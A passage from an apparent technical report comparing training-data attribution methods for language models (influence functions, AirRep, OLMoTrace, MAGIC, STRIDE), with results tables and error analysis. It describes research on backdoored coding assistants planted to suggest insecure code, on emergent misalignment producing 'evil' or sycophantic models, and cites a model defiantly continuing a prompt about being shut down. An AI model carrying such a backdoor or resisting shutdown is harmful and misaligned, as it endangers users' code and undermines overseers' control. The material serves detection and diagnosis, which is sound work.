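| Weighted word overlap | – | 0.025 | 0.249 | 0.100 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.148 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| LoGRA, small index | 1,152 | 0.133 | 0.248 | 0.138 |
| LoGRA, large index | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
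| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.461 | 0.262 |

The text embeddings come from a separate network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. They did as well as LoGRA's large index on SafeRLHF, perhaps because the most important feature of an example there is whether it is safe or unsafe. They were nearly useless on FLAN. The model's own last-layer representations had the lowest average in the table, which fits the LDS of 0.010 that *LoRIF* measured for representation similarity on GPT2-small.

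One reason for the poor scores is that similarity ignores the model's error on each training example, just as it did in the shortlists.

### Representer points

Representer-point methods add the missing error term. According to Ma and Nyarko's summary, these methods rewrite a prediction as a linear combination of training examples. This combination is exact for a network's last layer if training includes a penalty on large weights.

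Let $f_i$ be the features that the earlier layers produce for example $i$, and let $W$ be the last layer's weights, so that the output is $Wf_i$. Let $d_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. If the penalty is $\frac{\mu}{2}\|W\|^2$, the slope at the minimum is zero when $\frac1n\sum_i d_if_i^\top+\mu W=0$. Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the query's features gives

$$Wf_q=-\frac{1}{\mu n}\sum_i d_i\,(f_i\cdot f_q)$$

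Each training example contributes its similarity to the query multiplied by the model's error on that example. For an ordinary classifier, an example labeled "7" raises the query's score for "7" in proportion to $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's correct label. Similar examples with other labels lower the score. The formula doesn't require a query gradient or an inverse Hessian, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

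However, a training example's contribution can differ from its leave-one-out effect. Two copies of the same photograph make equal and possibly large contributions, but deleting one may hardly change the prediction, because retraining increases the error on the remaining copy and therefore increases its contribution. The formula also relies entirely on the last layer and treats the features as fixed, so it ignores how a training example influences the earlier layers. Yeh and colleagues found that relying on the last layer was misleading for language classifiers.

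### Learning a representation that predicts influence

AirRep, the method of Sun and colleagues, trains a text encoder so that similar representations indicate influence. The training data for the encoder comes from actual experiments with a language model:

1. Draw 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples from a large collection.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of 1,000 training examples each, and record each model's loss on every test example.
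3. Repeat with new draws until there are 100 such groups, or 10,000 fine-tuned models in all.
4. Train the encoder to predict, for pairs of subsets, which one led to the lower loss on a given test example.

Small differences in loss may be due to chance, so the fourth step ignores them and gives clearer differences more weight. The encoder starts as an ordinary text-embedding network with 30 million parameters.

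AirRep scores a subset by taking a weighted average of its members' scores. The weights grow exponentially with the size of each score, so a few relevant examples can outweigh many irrelevant ones. In a subset of two examples that score 2 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the subset scores 1.76 instead of the plain average of 1.

AirRep had the highest LDS on all four data sets. It used 48 times less storage than LoGRA's large index and could process about 80 times as many examples per second. But part of its lead came from the weighted average, which doesn't help rank single examples for one prediction. An encoder trained with plain averaging reached 0.198, much closer to LoGRA's 0.185. Sun and colleagues report that training with the weighted average also improved the representations themselves, so some of the extra gain probably applies to single examples too.

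An AirRep index for our million training examples would take up about 0.8 gigabytes. Encoding the query and comparing it with all of them should take well under a second. This is an estimate from the sizes involved, because Sun and colleagues' timings are for throughput.

The encoder uses only text, not the parameters of the model whose prediction it explains, so two models that gave the same response would get the same explanation. This allows the encoder to be reused on other models. An encoder trained on the 0.5-billion-parameter model worked about as well as the best gradient methods on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. But AirRep can only learn which kinds of example usually affect which kinds of response, so it cannot detect an unusual fault that one model has picked up from its training data.

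AirRep may also miss whatever its own training data lacked. Sun and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked example had the same safety label as the query in SafeRLHF. The rate was 87.2% for AirRep and 90.6% for the general text embeddings it started from. The researchers suggest AirRep did worse because the conversations used to train it contained no harmful content. This is a weakness for anyone using it to investigate harmful responses.

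The encoder also takes time to train. Sun and colleagues estimate that with about 475,000 training examples to process, AirRep and LoGRA take the same total time, 5.6 hours on one A100 accelerator. This includes training a version of the encoder good enough to beat LoGRA's small index. With more examples, AirRep is faster. In 24 hours, it could process over 100 million examples and LoGRA about 2 million. These figures are for fine-tuning. Applying the same method to pretraining would require pretraining many models on different subsets, which takes far more compute.

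### Tracing a trait instead of a response

A developer may want to know why a model has become sycophantic, not why it gave one sycophantic answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a particular response with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction $v$ in the activations (the numbers a layer produces), such as a direction associated with "evil" responses. If $a(q)$ is the activation for a query, the score of training example $i$ is, up to sign,

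$$\left(\nabla_\theta\,[v\cdot a(q)]\right)^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

This is no faster than an ordinary influence function, because it still requires a gradient for the query, a gradient for every training example and the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues make it faster through a series of simplifications.

Projection Difference is derived by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and then assuming that training on an example would change the activations in the same way for every query. The query then drops out of the formula, leaving the inner product of $v$ with the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations. Projection Difference approximates this gradient by the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the response the model would have written itself. A simpler score, Vector Filter, leaves out the model's own response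 and is just $v\cdot a(z_i)$.

| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times |

These times exclude calculating the inverse Hessian, so the full advantage of the simple methods is larger. The claim of a more than tenfold speedup applies only to Vector Filter. Neither simple method depends on the query, so one could compute the scores once and show them immediately. But every response that shows the trait would then get the same list of training examples. The list can help explain where the trait came from, but not why it appeared in one response and not another.

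Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly more generally. They used four data sets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each were benign. They ranked the examples for two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained models' responses were.

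Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every data set and both traits. The simple methods did well on medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples were similar to the behavior in question. On mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model more evil, so a method that only checks the content of an example can't detect that effect.

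In a second test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on real conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full data set raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, although the differences in the "evil" score are small. The test also concerns selecting data in bulk, where a method can misrank many individual examples without much harm.

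### Resemblance, matching text and causal effect

Saying that a training document explains a response can mean that the document resembles the response, contains its text or had an effect on it, and evidence for one of these meanings doesn't establish the others. Suppose a model writes that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. A travel guide in the training data may resemble the response because it makes the same point in different words. Hundreds of other pages may contain the exact phrase, but deleting any one of them would probably change nothing. A page that mentions the tower but not the fair might still have changed the response.

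OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's tool for tracing responses within seconds, finds text in the training data that matches the response. For each position in the response, it searches a sorted index of the training data for the text from that position to the end. The full text rarely occurs there, but the longest match must be next to the place where the text would fall in the sorted order, so one lookup is enough. OLMoTrace then keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, based on how common each token is. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by keyword similarity to the whole conversation.

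Unlike influence estimates, the matches are certain, but they are not always relevant. Liu and colleagues asked an expert to rate documents returned by an earlier version of the tool for relevance, on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43.

Small changes in wording can also break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed item. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method, because each new name split the match into shorter pieces that occur in many files.

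The text that matches training data may also not be the part of a response that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the OLMoTrace method to study a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision's share should be small because a decision takes only a few words, but a user would probably most want to know where the decision came from.

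In music, researchers have searched for resemblance because a generated song can be very close to an existing one without copying it exactly. Barnett et al. (2024) compared generated audio with more than five million song clips, set a threshold above which a match suggests memorization, and checked their measure in a listening study. *Computational Copyright* (2023) argues that regulators need a technical way to distribute royalties if they are to protect copyright owners without stifling innovation. Resemblance is useful for finding near-copies, but if it alone determined payment, the owner of a similar-sounding song would earn money even if the model would have produced the same output without training on that song.

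*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that looks for training examples with similar behavior. It is used to investigate backdoors, in which an attacker plants files in the fine-tuning data so that a coding assistant suggests insecure code in certain situations. A language model first summarizes what is unsafe about a reported suggestion. A code-embedding network then finds the training files with the most similar code, comparing one function at a time so that a short malicious passage doesn't get lost in a long file. Finally, the language model is used to check whether each candidate file has the same unsafe behavior.

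According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, CodeTracer checks 500 candidates, takes about 47 seconds, and costs about a third of a dollar per case. That is very fast for an investigation but too slow for a programmer waiting for a suggestion. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the planted files.

A company that still has the model and the fine-tuning data can compute new gradients, although Gao and colleagues say that gradient methods don't apply because companies don't keep the ones from fine-tuning. Most of the tests used 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones. For our 7-billion-parameter model, computing gradients for that many files of 2,048 tokens would take about five hours on one accelerator. CodeTracer's advantages are that it takes less than a minute and needs no access to the model's parameters.

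Its false positive rate would be low even if most of the files it flagged were clean, because it considers only 500 candidates. If those include all 20 planted files, flagging all 500 would flag 480 of the 80,000 clean files. That is a false positive rate of 0.6%, even though 96% of the flagged files would be clean. Help Net Security also points out that the study's three unsafe patterns, which include turning off certificate checks, are common in ordinary code. A clean file with the same mistake resembles the suggestion as much as a planted one does.

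Removing the files that CodeTracer identified brought the attack's success rate close to zero, which is good evidence that those files together had caused the behavior. The result doesn't show how much each file contributed. The evidence also comes from changing the training data, not from the resemblance CodeTracer used to find the files.

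## Do the fast estimates still find the examples that matter?

The shortcuts lose accuracy. FASTIF's fastest shortlist can contain no more than about 20% of the most influential examples, and LoRIF's three-second index has about a third of EK-FAC's LDS. But even a slow, careful influence calculation can rank the wrong examples highest, because an influence function only estimates what retraining would do, and the estimate is often poor on large networks.

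### Three sources of error

Suppose a fast method gives a training example the score $\hat s$, and an exact influence calculation on the same model gives $I$. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the query's loss when we retrain once without the example, and $\bar\Delta$ the average of that change over many pairs of training runs. The total error then splits into three parts:

$$\Delta-\hat s=\underbrace{(\Delta-\bar\Delta)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{(\bar\Delta-I)}_{\text{formula}}+\underbrace{(I-\hat s)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

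Approximation error comes from shortcuts such as compressed gradients, simplified curvature and shortlists that leave out influential examples. Researchers can measure it on small models, without retraining, by comparing the fast estimates with the full calculation. FASTIF's high correlation with the full calculation measures only this kind of error, not error from chance or from the formula itself.

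Even if a computer could invert the full Hessian, formula error would remain, because it comes from the straight-line estimate and the derivation's other assumptions. A network retrained from scratch can also end up with quite different parameters.

Chance error comes from variation between training runs. Suppose removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.002 on average, but the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference in loss between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, or 35 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 5,000 pairs of runs.

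These errors compound. Suppose the fast scores correlate at 0.8 with exact influence, exact influence correlates at 0.5 with the average effects, and the average effects correlate at 0.5 with the results of one retraining. If the errors are unrelated, the fast scores correlate with that retraining at only $0.8\times0.5\times0.5=0.2$. Removing all the approximation error would raise this to 0.25.

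### Influence functions in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough that they could invert its Hessian exactly, which rules out error from approximating the inverse. They trained it to classify iris flowers and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. They then took the sixth of the training examples with the most influence on that query and retrained the network without each one in turn.

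Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and actual effects when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping. Like damping, weight decay adds the same positive curvature in every direction, but it is part of the training loss, while damping changes only the influence calculation.

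The estimates were also less accurate for larger networks. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered the correlation considerably. An iterative solver was only slightly less accurate than the exact inverse, so most of the error on this small problem came from the formula.

Basu and colleagues then tested larger image networks. For each test image, they retrained the network without each of the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, leaving out one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

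| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each entry comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a correlation could easily be off by 0.15, and small differences mean little. The overall decline from the smallest network to the largest is clearer. Weight decay helped less here than on the flowers. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation for VGG13 was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it.

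On the small MNIST network, the estimates were good for the 100 training images with the highest scores, but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile. This is partly reassuring, since a person who wants an explanation sees only the top of the list. But an important image could still be missing from the top.

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images and a ResNet-50 of 25.5 million parameters. For two random test images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was itself unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the data for two more passes, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A shift shared by every retrained model wouldn't lower the correlation, but models that are still changing this much could easily differ randomly from run to run, which would. We therefore can't tell from the low correlations how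 much of the error came from the influence function. Basu and colleagues suggest testing the removal of groups of images instead.

### The proximal Bregman response function

A 2022 comparison by Bae and colleagues also found that influence functions on neural networks agree poorly with retraining. They argue that influence functions are good estimates of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how a trained model responds to a change in one example's weight when there are penalties for changing its predictions and parameters. Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check EK-FAC.

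In symbols, the new parameters are

$$\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_t\left[\frac1n\sum_jD_j(t,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|t-\theta\|^2+\varepsilon L(z_i;t)\right]$$

with $\varepsilon=-1/n$ for removal. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on training example $j$ has moved. If $\ell_j$ is the loss as a function of the output, $f$ is the original output and $f'$ is the new one, then

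$$D_j=\ell_j(f')-\ell_j(f)-\nabla\ell_j(f)\cdot(f'-f)$$

For half the squared error, this simplifies to $\tfrac12(f'-f)^2$. The label no longer appears, so the penalty keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones, including those that were wrong.

When $\varepsilon=0$, both penalties are zero at $\theta$, so the minimum is there whether or not training had converged. The curvature at that point is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ plus the damping. The same calculus as before gives the damped influence formula, a movement of $\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$. The formula therefore matches the true movement of the minimum for small changes by construction, and Bae and colleagues tested experimentally whether the match still holds for a change of $1/n$.

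The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how far this can be from removal. The fitted value is 4, and retraining without the 10 moves it to 2. With damping of 1, the PBRF minimizes

$$\tfrac12(t-4)^2+\tfrac12(t-4)^2-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12(t-10)^2$$

which gives 3.14. The damped influence estimate is 3.25. It is close to the PBRF, but both cover less than half of the real movement. With one parameter, damping leaves the ranking alone, but in a network it can change that too.

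Bae and colleagues traced the gap between influence estimates and retraining to five causes. Three are ways the PBRF differs from retraining without the example: it starts from the trained parameters, penalizes moving away from them, and doesn't continue unfinished training. The other two are the linear approximation and errors in solving for the inverse. The first three accounted for most of the gap, so a better solver wouldn't close it.

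The PBRF may be good enough for a developer looking for mislabeled or unusual examples, as Bae and colleagues argue. It is much less suitable for a publisher who wants to know whether a model would have given the same response without training on a certain article. The article might have shaped what the model learned early in training even if the finished model no longer depends on it, and the PBRF would miss that early influence.

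### Treating the effect as a shift between distributions

Retraining also gives a different result each time. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes over training runs. Removing it could change the average loss or how much the loss varies.

Suppose 70% of models trained with a certain image classify a query as "7", compared with 60% of models trained without it. The image helps, but a single retraining test could easily suggest that it was harmful. If we independently train one model with the image and one without, they will agree 54% of the time, differ in the expected direction 28% of the time, and differ in the opposite direction 18% of the time.

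Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions are a limiting case of this approach, without assuming that the loss is convex. This helps explain why influence functions can be useful on networks that break the assumptions of the classical derivation. Under this interpretation, however, the score describes how an example affects what this kind of training tends to produce, while a user usually wants to know about the one model that gave the response.

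### Tests on language models

Li and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The researchers attribute this to errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in a language model's parameters may not correspond to a change in its behavior.

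Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked more closely at what happens when the scores are used to change the training data. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the target behavior was declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They selected the 2.5% of examples ranked most helpful to this behavior and the 2.5% ranked most harmful. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and retrained each model with the data in the same order.

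Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved the behavior in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't help. Rewriting the examples' responses affected the behavior much more, and also more than rewriting random examples did.

A second experiment, on refusing unsafe requests, gave similar results. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test where a higher score means a safer model. The unchanged model scored 0.841.

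| Change to the selected examples | Ranked most helpful | Ranked most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |

Deleting the examples rated helpful and deleting those rated harmful left the model with the same score. If the influence estimates were right, the first deletion would have lowered the score and the second would have raised it. Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones raised it, the reverse of the prediction. The differences are small, though, and could be partly due to chance.

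The success of rewriting suggests that EK-FAC finds examples related to the behavior. Many of the examples from both ends of the ranking in the main experiment involved questions without an answer. But rewriting changes what an example teaches, and influence scores aren't designed to predict the effect of that change. A user shown these examples might reasonably conclude that they are relevant, but not that the model would have behaved differently without them. The experiment is also a hard test for influence functions, because in some data sets it removed the influence of thousands of examples at once, and it measured a general behavior instead of one response.

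Sindlinger and colleagues found that the examples their methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the construction or fact in question. They also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Sometimes a fast gradient method does little better than picking examples at random. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* trained a small language model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 texts that the model generated. One training step on the top example from TrackStar, a fast gradient method, changed the probability of the text by an average of 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random example and 159% for the top result of a keyword search. With the top ten examples, the change was 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for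 random selection. The comparison may be unfair to TrackStar, because it left out the method's adjustment for the queries and counted decreases in probability as well as increases. The result also conflicts with that of Chang and colleagues, whose gradient method beat keyword search on a similar test.

The study's own method, DABGO, scored 134% with one example and 78% with ten. It trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This takes two forward passes over the whole training set for each query, or about 19 hours in our 7-billion-parameter example. Retraining without the top-ranked examples supported the method, but for only four generated texts.

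### Following the training run step by step

Trajectory-based methods, such as TracIn, use the course of training as well as the final parameters. The more exact ones follow every step. Suppose example $i$ was part of the update at step $s$, and we want to know what would have happened if that one update had left it out. If the optimizer is plain gradient descent, the estimated change in the query's loss is, up to a constant for the batch size,

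$$\eta_s\,g_q^\top\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the example's gradient at step $s$, $g_q$ is the query's gradient at the end of training, and $\eta_t$ and $H_t$ are the step size and Hessian at step $t$. Each later step partly undoes the change the example made to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, 50 steps leave 0.5% of the change in a direction with curvature 1 and 95% in a direction with curvature 0.01.

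Most language models are trained with a different optimizer, AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each parameter according to its recent gradients. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for AdamW and compares both formulas with actual retraining. Each retraining run left one example out of one update and kept the rest of the training the same, which avoids most of the chance error. The table gives the rank correlations.

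| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlation for both models. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error was larger with a high learning rate and for examples that the model saw long before the end of training, because small errors at each step add up. So even a method with a full record of training may be least reliable for the data that the model saw first.

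These results apply to trajectory-based methods, but they raise a doubt about ordinary influence functions too. The choice of optimizer probably matters for language models, although it wouldn't affect the formula much at a true minimum, and the fast methods rarely account for it. The retraining test was also easier than full removal, since a model may see the same example in several updates.

### When no single example matters much

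Sometimes there may be no influential example to find. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into an image. They found that once a model has enough training data, you can often leave out any single image, or all of any one artist's work, without affecting a generated image.

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) avoid retraining by building a model that makes deletion easy. They train separate component models on different but overlapping parts of the data, and combine them to generate images. MIT's *When AI art has no author* calls the combined model a "diffusion ensemble". To remove a training image, Dai and Gifford switch off every component trained on it. The remaining components were trained without the image, so its influence is completely gone and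 no one has to estimate it.

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reports that any one source mattered less as the training set grew, which Dai and Gifford call "attribution decay". One of the models was trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, and Dai and Gifford generated alternative versions of an image with each artist left out in turn.

This is a serious problem for explanations that list only a few training examples. Some examples will rank highest even if every effect is tiny. Suppose 1,000 examples each raise the log-probability of a response by 0.01. Removing any one of them would lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.495, but if the effects add up, removing all 1,000 would make the response about 22,000 times less likely. The top five examples would explain almost nothing, even if the method had ranked them perfectly. An explanation should therefore give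 the estimated size of each effect as well as its rank. Many fast methods can't do this, because they rescale the gradients or report only relative scores.

An accurate influence estimate would also be close to zero here, so the result doesn't show that influence functions are inaccurate. The training data as a whole, or a large group of similar images, could still have a large effect. Dai and Gifford describe outputs as "often" unattributable, which leaves room for exceptions, such as an image that a model has memorized. They tested ensembles of diffusion models, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a single large model or to text. A rare fact that appears in only one document may well be traceable to that document.

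Grouping examples may be more informative than looking at them one by one. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should use attribution to find properties of the data, such as quality, content or structure, that help a model gain an ability. They could then test those properties on new data. The paper calls the study of such links "capability provenance", a term it takes from Matlin and colleagues. Averaging scores over a group also reduces noise. If the errors in 10,000 documents' scores are independent, the error in their average is 100 times smaller. But errors that the documents share, such as those caused by the wrong optimizer, don't average out. An average also shows only what a kind of data tends to do, so a developer looking for one faulty document would still need the individual scores.

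### Differentiating through training

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, removes most of the formula error by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives every training example a weight and treats training as one long calculation that turns those weights into a final model. The derivative of the query's loss with respect to an example's weight, called a metagradient, is the exact effect of a very small change in that weight. MAGIC needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it does require training steps that are smooth enough to differentiate.

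MAGIC still estimates the effect of full removal by linear extrapolation. It also fixes every random choice in training, so the same example weights always produce the same model. This avoids the chance error because MAGIC estimates the effect on one particular training run, whereas distributional attribution considers all the runs that might have happened.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a language model with 92 million. The researchers removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and repeated this 300 times. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.91 on the image classifier and 0.995 on the language model. Removing 5% of the data lowered the image classifier's LDS to 0.78, because the straight-line estimate had to extrapolate further. These scores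 are far higher than any others in this report, but part of the difference comes from fixing the random choices. The language-model test covered only fine-tuning, on 2,048 examples.

Each query needs its own backward pass through training, called a replay, which takes about as much computation as training the model. If our 7-billion-parameter model trained once on the million examples, a replay would take at least 29 hours on one accelerator. Extra accelerators would help less than they do with a search through training gradients, because a replay must go through the training steps in sequence. A replay also requires a full record of the training run, so an outsider who has only the finished model can't run one.

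Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by combining queries. A replay of a weighted sum of queries gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Suppose two training examples have influence scores of 3 and 1 for one query, and 3 and −1 for another. A replay of the sum gives 6 and 0. An extra forward pass of differentiation shows how strongly each query follows this pattern, and the method estimates scores of 3 and 0 for both queries. The estimates keep the score that the queries share but lose the second example's scores of 1 and −1, which cancel in the sum.

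The two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose the weights differently. MAGE is designed to minimize the total error in the scores, so queries with large scores count for more. SPELL is designed to give every query a good ranking. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | Replays | LDS, image classifier | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
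| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Cutting the replays to a fifth therefore roughly halved the LDS. On the image classifier, MAGE with 100 replays recovered the full set of scores with a relative error of only 0.16, but its LDS was lower than SPELL's. MAGE focused on the queries with the largest scores, which may not include the one a user cares about. Neither method shortens the wait for a single query, because one query still needs one replay.

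### Simulating changes to subsets of the data

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids both replays and gradients of the full model. It divides the training data into several hundred overlapping subsets and learns a small adjustment for each one, which changes the model's output using the model's internal activations. It trains each adjustment to improve predictions on its own subset, leave other predictions alone and combine additively with the other adjustments.

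For a new query, STRIDE applies each adjustment in turn and records how much the query's loss changes. It then looks for a small set of training examples that could explain all the changes. This is like testing blood samples in overlapping pools: if only three pools test positive and just one person's blood is in all three, that person is probably the source. If about 50 examples matter out of 11.4 million, the theory suggests that on the order of 600 subsets are needed. The method therefore depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples. If attribution decay also occurs in language models, that assumption would be less safe.

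Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on the pretraining data of four language models. On the largest, with 1.38 billion parameters, it had an LDS of 0.167, compared with 0.128 for general text embeddings and 0.114 for LoGRA. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one H100 accelerator, while LoGRA would have taken an estimated 52 hours and AirRep an estimated 116. The text embeddings took three hours. STRIDE also had the highest LDS on the three smaller models, though its score never exceeded 0.18. On fine-tuning data, it scored higher than AirRep on two data sets and lower on two others.

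STRIDE is fast for a pretraining method, but its scores are still low. Chance variation may account for some of this. Another possible reason is that STRIDE learns its adjustments without retraining the language model. Improving the model's predictions on a subset only approximates what the model would have learned from it, perhaps poorly.

Dagli and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model the beginning of a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and the model continued it defiantly. STRIDE ranked a guide for federal contractors during a government shutdown as the most influential document. The guide may have affected the response, or it may have ranked highest only because it also mentions a shutdown. An LDS below 0.2 on smaller models gives little reason to trust one top-ranked document, and finding out whether the guide had an effect would require retraining the model without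 it.
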